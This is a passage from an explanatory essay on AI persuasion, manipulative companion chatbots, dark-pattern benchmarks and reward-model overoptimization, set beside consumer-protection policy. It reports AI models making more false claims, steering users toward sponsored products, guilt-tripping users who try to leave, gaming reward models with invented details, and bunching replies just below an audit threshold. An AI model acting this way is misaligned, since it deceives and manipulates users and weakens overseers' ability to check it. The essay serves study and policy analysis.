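The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. They therefore produced more inaccurate claims per conversation (roughly 6.6 instead of 0.9), but also more accurate ones (about 15.5 instead of 4.7).

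### Why the number of claims mattered

Tailoring arguments to each person raised persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, though much of the worry about AI persuasion has focused on it. The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions at random, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising persuasion by 2.29 points more than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

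Models were less accurate when they made more claims. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

In a second set of experiments, which examined why claims matter, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than these debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while they took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human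 length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the same debaters after they had been coached.

An abundance of factual claims may persuade people by acting as a cue that the speaker knows the subject. A person usually needs some knowledge of a subject to make many such claims about it, but a model can produce them in seconds whether or not they are right. Each claim might instead add a little persuasion, or more claims might make it more likely that one suits the listener.

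Listeners were poor at telling false claims from true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also associated as strongly as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. This fits the prediction that the losses are concentrated in what people can't check at the time.

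The evidence is mixed on the fifth prediction, that the feature causing the effect may be one nobody was watching. As in the feeding trials, the most popular explanation accounted for only a small part of the effect. But researchers already suspected that information mattered, and had included it among the eight strategies. In the 2026 experiments, nearly all of the AI's advantage over people disappeared after adjusting for the number of claims. This is evidence against the prediction, although the comparison is between AI and people, not between an optimized model and an unoptimized one.

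The best-of-n result is more favourable to it. Selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, or 15%. Each claim could have a larger effect for these models, which made few claims to begin with. Even so, most of the gain may have come from something nobody has yet identified.

These effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

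### Training on simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models (Qwen and Llama, about eight billion parameters each) to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 members of the public, who each read two versions of a message and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the version that most of these simulated readers preferred.

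The table shows results for a variant of this method in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. This variant won slightly more often on average. A win rate of 50% would mean that training hadn't helped.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with misstatements, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
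| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but misstatements became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

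Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Each test used 1,024 products, candidates or articles, so Llama's sales training produced about three more misleading pitches. Qwen's social media training raised the number of false posts much more, from 17 to 49.

Success and falsehood were also only loosely related. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won barely more often, while Llama's posts became more accurate and won more often. The paper's summary overstates the link by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from two different ways of training Llama, and the version that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in deceptive pitches.

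The results also depend on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies. The trained models still won more often, and misleading sales pitches still increased on average, but false claims in campaign statements did not.

El and Zou also tested one of the sales models on real people, who chose its product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). That is very close to the simulated result, so the model's appeal was not specific to GPT-4o-mini. But participants judged only which description would make people more likely to buy. Real customers can also return a product, so a company that trained its model on purchases that customers kept might get a more honest one. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and may punish invented claims.

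The study is a weaker test of the prediction that competition spreads a practice. Each winning message in training beat another message from the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether rival companies would copy a winning message or buyers would stop trusting such messages.

### Selling on instruction

A company can get a model to sell by instructing it to, without training it for that purpose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. In an ordinary search that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%.

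Only 22.3% of those who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias, and "Sponsored" labels with a warning didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's effect. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used search, whether or not the chatbot was promoting anything, so a company would not have learned from satisfaction ratings that its chatbot was steering customers.

The loss to customers is less clear. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. In every condition, people were about as likely to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, though about 5% of those in the promotion conditions changed their minds once they learned what had happened.

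Instructions can also serve a good cause. In the last of the 2026 persuasion experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI instructed to explain what donations achieve raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Neither this experiment nor the bookshop one shows what a model would learn if it were rewarded for sales or donations.

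### When a user says goodbye

Most companion apps earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how the apps' chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o hold 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps and say goodbye at the end of each conversation. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

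One tactic closely resembles a scarcity cue. The chatbot accepts the goodbye but says it wants to add one more thing first, which suggests that the user will miss something by leaving. Like a shop displaying a false countdown timer, the chatbot can easily send this message whether or not it has anything to add.

The researchers had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then sent them one of six replies. In a second experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies, then rated how much they would want to stop using such an app. The researchers worded the neutral reply differently in the two experiments.

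| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Guilt: "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

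The hint kept people talking longest and didn't make them want to quit the app any more than a neutral goodbye did. Guilt and coercion also prolonged conversations, but they made people more inclined to quit the app. Some of the extra messages were complaints, and anger partly explained why people sent more messages. In a sample of people who kept talking after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

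In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. The snack auction and the cookie jar showed a similar pattern. A company that chose whichever reply kept people talking longest would choose the hint, and checking whether users wanted to quit would give it no reason to reconsider.

The harm in any one conversation is probably slight, since the hint kept people an average of 82 seconds longer. Some may have stayed because it would be rude to leave while someone has one more thing to say. The experiments can't show what happens when an app does this every evening for a year.

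### Training, role-play or product design?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these replies come from training, developers' instructions or an accident of fine-tuning. The replies could also come from role-play, since stories contain many lovers who beg their partners to stay, and users write many of the characters on these apps.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion produced messages threatening suicide when she tried to break up with it. Another user had based the character on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so that description may have prompted the threats even if the model had not been trained to retain users.

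Other participants described milder behaviour. One woman's companion followed everything she said with another question, and when she said goodbye, its response made her less sure about deleting the app. Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online communities and public posts, so the interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

Some ways of keeping users don't need a language model. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five companion apps and found that three, Replika, Linky and Paradot, gave people in-app currency for opening the app each day. Linky and Paradot also gave it to people for turning on notifications. The researchers recorded 171 features that made the characters seem human. They traced 67 to the interface and 84 to the model's text, and couldn't tell which of the two produced the other 20. The model's text may also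 reflect hidden instructions from the developer, so the 84 aren't necessarily products of training.

There is still little evidence on how users fare over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up 439 chatbot users and found that the heaviest users at first tended to remain heavy users. It also found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Like the survey of Character.AI users, it can't show that the chatbots were the cause, and it doesn't isolate the effect of manipulative replies.

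### Testing models for manipulative design

Benchmarks test the model by itself, without the app. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts and used three AI judges to look for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. The judges found such behaviour in 48% of replies on average. "User retention", which mostly means trying to build a false sense of friendship, appeared in 77% of the replies to prompts designed to test for it. The rate ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Sycophancy appeared in only 13%.

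The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users meet them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes the result as dark patterns in roughly half of conversations, but each "conversation" was a single reply to one prompt. The models tested are also several generations old.

The benchmark helps separate possible causes because it leaves out the private instructions that companies add to their products. Models from the same company tended to score alike, which suggests that training affects the scores. But the researchers didn't test any model before and after a particular stage of training, so they can't tell whether rewards for approval or engagement were responsible.

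A newer benchmark, ImpactBench, simulates longer conversations to assess what happens to the person as well as what the model writes. Asking users whether they spotted the manipulation would not be enough. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people who recognized a manipulative design still reported that it had influenced them.

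## What has brought judgment and welfare back together?

People can recognize a manipulative design and still respond to it, so warnings may not protect them. Governments and AI developers have also tried to change the options people judge, ban false cues, and measure something closer to welfare.

### Warning labels and help for raters

Since 2016, Chile has required packaged foods that exceed set limits for calories, sugar, sodium or saturated fat to carry a black octagonal warning with the words "high in" for each excess. The same law barred schools from selling these foods and companies from advertising them to children.

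Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in food purchases after the Chilean policies on food labelling, marketing, and sales in schools*, compared what households bought with what earlier trends predicted. Calories from products above the law's limits fell by about 24%. But households bought more of other products, so total calories from packaged food and drink fell by only 3.5%, about 16 per person a day. Total sugar fell by about 10%. The rules on labelling, marketing and school sales took effect together, so the study can't show the effect of the labels alone.

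Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) found in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* that shoppers switched away from products with warning labels mostly when they had wrongly believed those products were healthy. A warning on a breakfast cereal may surprise them more than one on a candy bar, which tells them little they didn't know.

Raters of AI replies can also get help spotting problems they would otherwise miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticize code written by another model. Judges preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring error. The model also found hundreds of errors in training examples that raters had marked as flawless. But it sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead a rater who would otherwise have been right.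 People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The study didn't measure how much better a model would serve users after training on the improved ratings.

### More comparisons and more reward models

Even perfectly informed raters can't rate every reply, so the reward model still has to predict their choices. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an October study, tested several ways to make its mistakes less costly. In economics, *rent-seeking* means gaining income without creating anything of equal value, for example by winning favours from a regulator. The researchers treat the language model as a firm and the reward model as its regulator. They define

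$$\text{rent} = \text{reward model's score} - \text{true score}$$

with both scores measured in standard deviations. If training raises the reward model's score by 2 and the true score by 1.2, then 0.8 of the gain, or 40%, is rent. The "true" score came from two larger reward models, so this experiment, like the one by Gao and colleagues, shows one model imperfectly predicting another.

Training the reward models on more comparisons greatly reduced rent's share of the gain. When the researchers kept the best of 64 replies, that share was 42% with 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

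Which replies people compare also matters. In *iterated* training, developers have raters compare the current model's replies, retrain the reward model on the results, and train the language model again. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced overoptimization over successive rounds, though each round helped less than the one before. Fresh comparisons won't help if raters like flattery, because they will favor it again in each new round.

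Another remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest score any of them gives. Suppose three reward models score an honest reply 2, 2 and 2, and a padded one 5, 4 and 1. The padded reply has the higher average, but the honest one wins because its lowest score is higher. The method fails when the models share a mistake. If all three gave the padded reply a 4, it would win. Reward models built on the same pretrained model tend to make similar errors, and models trained on the same comparisons may too.

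Wang and colleagues tried this with two reward models built on different pretrained models but trained on the same comparisons. When they trained a language model with both, AI judges preferred its replies to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when they used a single reward model. With both, replies also grew to 728 tokens on average, perhaps because both reward models scored longer replies higher.

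### Reformulated food and the KL penalty

People don't need better judgment if fewer of the available options are tempting but bad for them. Chile's law also had this effect, because companies could avoid a label by changing the recipe. Reyes, Taillie and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in the amount of nutrients of packaged foods and beverages*, found that the share of products above at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% after the law took effect.

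Britain's tax on sugary drinks gave companies a stronger reason to change their recipes. Since 2018, manufacturers and importers have paid it on most soft drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) found that by early 2019, the share of drinks above this threshold was about 34 percentage points lower than earlier trends predicted. Drinkers didn't need to read a label or change their minds about sweetness. Companies may have been able to change so many recipes because people often like several versions about equally, as they did with Dr Pepper's syrup.

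Reformulation changes only what the rule measures. Barahona and colleagues found that Chilean products bunched just below the labelling limits, and companies can replace sugar with sweeteners. A limit on sugar also gives companies no reason to adopt textures that slow eating, which reduced intake in the Dutch trial.

The KL penalty limits the options in a similar way, by reducing a model's reward as it moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't improve true quality at a given distance from that point, but it can still help by stopping the model before it moves too far.

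In the main runs by Wang and colleagues, which used a penalty, true quality rose and then levelled off, while the reward model's score kept climbing. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain was rent. The clearest decline in quality, in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, was only 0.067 standard deviations. With two stronger penalties, the decline was at most 0.007. The penalty seems to have prevented most of the harm from further training, but that training still didn't improve quality.

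Nor did it stop the models from learning bad habits. The researchers asked about 300 studies, towns, laws and other things that don't exist. They also asked ordinary factual questions. Neither type of reward model could check facts, but they favoured different replies:

- Reward models based on Qwen favoured confident details. Language models trained with them invented details in 97% to 100% of the replies about nonexistent things, up from 83% and 95% before training.
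- Reward models based on Llama favoured a show of diligence. Language models trained with them left 67% and 98% of the ordinary questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and usually explained how to look up the answer instead.

Sycophancy did not increase, because replies that repeated a user's wrong suggestion scored about as well as those that didn't. The researchers suspect it would have increased if a reward model had scored agreement higher.

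The starting models already invented details and left some questions unanswered, which may be why the penalty did little to discourage either behavior. The penalty may fail altogether if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

### Banning false deadlines

A ban on a false cue is stricter than a reformulation rule, which lets a company sell what it likes below a threshold. A 2005 EU directive prohibits sellers from falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush people's decisions, and British law contains the same ban. In the European check of Black Friday sales, at least 9% of traders still used misleading pressure selling, so the ban also needs enforcement.

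Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now fine companies without going to court. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) puts the maximum fine at £300,000 or 10% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. In November 2025 the CMA opened its first eight cases under these powers. Mondaq reports that the cases followed a review of more than 400 businesses, and that 100 businesses received letters about practices such as hidden fees and misleading timers.

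In October 2026, two of the cases ended in fines for false deadlines. According to Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026), the furniture seller Wayfair paid £4.8 million because some products in its "24-hour flash sales" were available at the same price or less after the sale ended. Appliances Direct paid £1.2 million because its discount codes kept reappearing after the supposed deadline. In *Direct consumer enforcement*, Cochrane (2026), writing for the regulator, says the regulator has settled seven of the first eight cases and will keep pursuing misleading time limits.

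Australian fines have been smaller. *ACCC fines James Lane and Vuly $59,400 over sales that ran past their end dates* (Rijo, 2026) describes a timer on Vuly's site that restarted twice while the offer improved from up to 30% off to up to 45% off. Some customers who hurried may have paid more than those who ignored the timer. James Lane, the other retailer fined, had planned its extension in advance.

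Whether a fine deters sellers depends on how likely it is. Suppose a false timer raises sales by 1.5%, the average gain Qubit reported for time limits. A shop with £100 million in annual sales would sell £1.5 million more and might keep £300,000 of that as profit. If the shop had a 5% chance of being fined each year, the fine would have to exceed £6 million to make the timer unprofitable. At 2%, it would have to exceed £15 million, which is more than the £10 million maximum for a shop of that size. Bad publicity and refunds would add to the cost, but because fines are capped, regulators may still have to catch more offenders.

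### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on November 11, would replace the 2005 directive. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) lists false claims that a product is almost sold out among the practices the proposal would ban. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, and it would apply 12 months after coming into force.

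EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains three changes that matter for false scarcity:

- Every trader with an online interface would have to avoid designs likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A similar rule already exists, but it covers only online platforms.
- The Commission could add designs to a list of banned ones without waiting for a new law.
- The Commission could investigate major cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

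The second change is meant to deal with sellers who respond to a ban by switching to a cue that isn't yet regulated. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome it in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but object that the Commission could update only the digital part of the list. They also point to a separate clause against any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new rules.

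Even a long list may miss cues that are true but engineered. A hotel that releases its rooms to a booking site one at a time can truthfully say "1 room left". A regulator might call that manipulative under the general rule, but would have to argue the case, which would be much harder than proving that a timer restarts.

### Penalizing known tricks

Developers can subtract points when a model wins approval through length or formatting, but, as with a list of banned designs, they have to know the trick first. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the problem known tricks could explain. They wrote eight rules that each removed one habit from a reply, such as bullet points, disclaimers or repeated sentences, and scored the reply again. Together, the rules accounted for 6% to 30% of the rent that models had gained in reinforcement learning. Adding an estimate for length brought the total to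 at most half. Much of the rest seems to have come from content, such as invented details, which is harder to remove by rule.

The researchers also trained a model with a penalty that kept its replies near their original length. AI judges preferred these replies to the starting model's 60.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the model trained without the penalty. In that model family, longer replies tended to be slightly better as well as higher-scoring, so the penalty probably cut some useful content along with the padding. Similarly, a regulator that banned all low-stock notices in shops would remove the accurate ones, which can help people decide when to buy.

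### How often should anyone check?

An audit doesn't require a list of tricks. A developer picks some replies during training and scores them by a better but more expensive method. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a reply that escaped audit kept the reward model's score, while an audited reply received

$$\text{true score} - F \times \max(0,\ \text{rent} - \tau)$$

where $F$ sets the size of the fine and $\tau$ is the amount of rent the auditor tolerates. Suppose a reply has a true score of 0.5 and its rent exceeds the tolerance by 1. With $F = 5$, an audit gives it −4.5. With $F = 50$, an audit gives it −49.5. If the developer audits 20% of replies in the first case and 2% in the second, the average fine is the same.

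A simple economic theory of crime predicts that the two policies should deter equally well. They didn't.

| Training method | Share of replies audited | $F$ | How often judges preferred the result to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | none | 66.6% |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Intermediate audits | 5% | 20 | about 70.8% |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
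| Audits of suspicious replies | 8.2% (5% planned) | 20 | 73.1% |

Rare, severe audits cut the share of the gain that was rent from 41% to 20%, but the judges rated the replies barely better. One likely reason is that a few enormous fines dominated the updates to the model. This has more to do with how reinforcement learning works than with how companies behave, and the researchers make no claims about real regulators.

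Audits also supply better scores, which could improve a model even without deterrence. To separate the two effects, the researchers audited 5% of replies but imposed no fines. Judges preferred the resulting model 68.0% of the time, so most of the improvement at the 5% audit rate seems to have come from the fines.

Auditing suspicious replies gave the best result in the table, but it used more audits than planned, and per audit it was about as effective as random checking. It may also train a model to produce replies that fall just below the threshold for an audit. The auditors flagged a reply when two reward models disagreed about it by more than a set amount, and the trained model's scores bunched slightly just below that amount. The excess was 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits, which had no threshold. This difference could still be due to chance, and the overall audit rate rose,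 so the model wasn't avoiding audits on a large scale. Chilean food companies had similarly kept products just below the limits for warning labels.

The cost of auditing depends on who or what does it. Training produced 307,200 replies, so auditing 20% of them takes about 61,000 checks. Another model can do these cheaply, but it may miss the same errors as the reward model. Experts would need more than 5,000 hours at five minutes a reply. The language models also had only one to two billion parameters, so the same audit rate may not suit a much larger one.

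### Asking after the outcome is known

A better check may still judge a reply before anyone knows its effects. A shop can wait to see how many products customers return, but at the discount retailer waiting would not have changed the decision, because returns rose too little to cancel out the extra sales. Asking customers a month later whether they were glad they bought the product would come closer to measuring their welfare.

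*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer who rates the advice immediately may reward a chatbot for making a product sound right for them. The paper tests a method called *hindsight simulation*, in which a language model first simulates what would happen next, such as the customer buying the product and discovering whether it has the feature they wanted. Developers then train the chatbot on a rating given after the simulation.

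The delay matters because it can change which answer scores higher. Suppose customers give a chatbot 9 out of 10 for saying that a television has a certain feature and 6 for admitting that it doesn't know. If that claim is wrong half the time, and disappointed customers would lower their rating to 1, the confident answer averages 5 in hindsight. The honest answer then scores higher, as long as its rating stays at 6.

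The researchers found that training on immediate ratings could raise satisfaction while leaving customers worse off. In an experiment with real people, the chatbot trained with hindsight satisfied users more and helped them reach their goals more often. Hindsight training is one of the few remedies tested on both approval and a separate measure of help.

The method depends on how accurate the simulation is. A language model can easily simulate finding out whether a television has a feature, because the researchers can supply the answer, but it would have much more trouble predicting how someone will judge advice about a divorce five years later. People can also fail to notice a loss in hindsight. In the sponsored-bookshop experiment, they were about as likely to keep their book whether or not a chatbot had steered them to it.

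### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how their models should behave. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that Claude should not flatter people or try to maximize engagement or reliance. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only for the reasons they would return to a trusted person who cares about them. It accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, so it judges welfare by people's considered preferences.

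OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which instructs its models to help users instead of flattering them or always agreeing, and to support their relationships with other people. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came to do. But it also looks at whether they return each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That sign is ambiguous, since people can return to ChatGPT, like party guests to a bowl of potato chips, for more than one reason.

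Written policies have not guaranteed compliance. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, but two months later OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update without requiring a test for sycophancy.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models later that year. Anthropic reported some sycophancy in every model it examined from either company except OpenAI's o3. Those models are now several generations old, so the result doesn't show how well current ones follow the policies.
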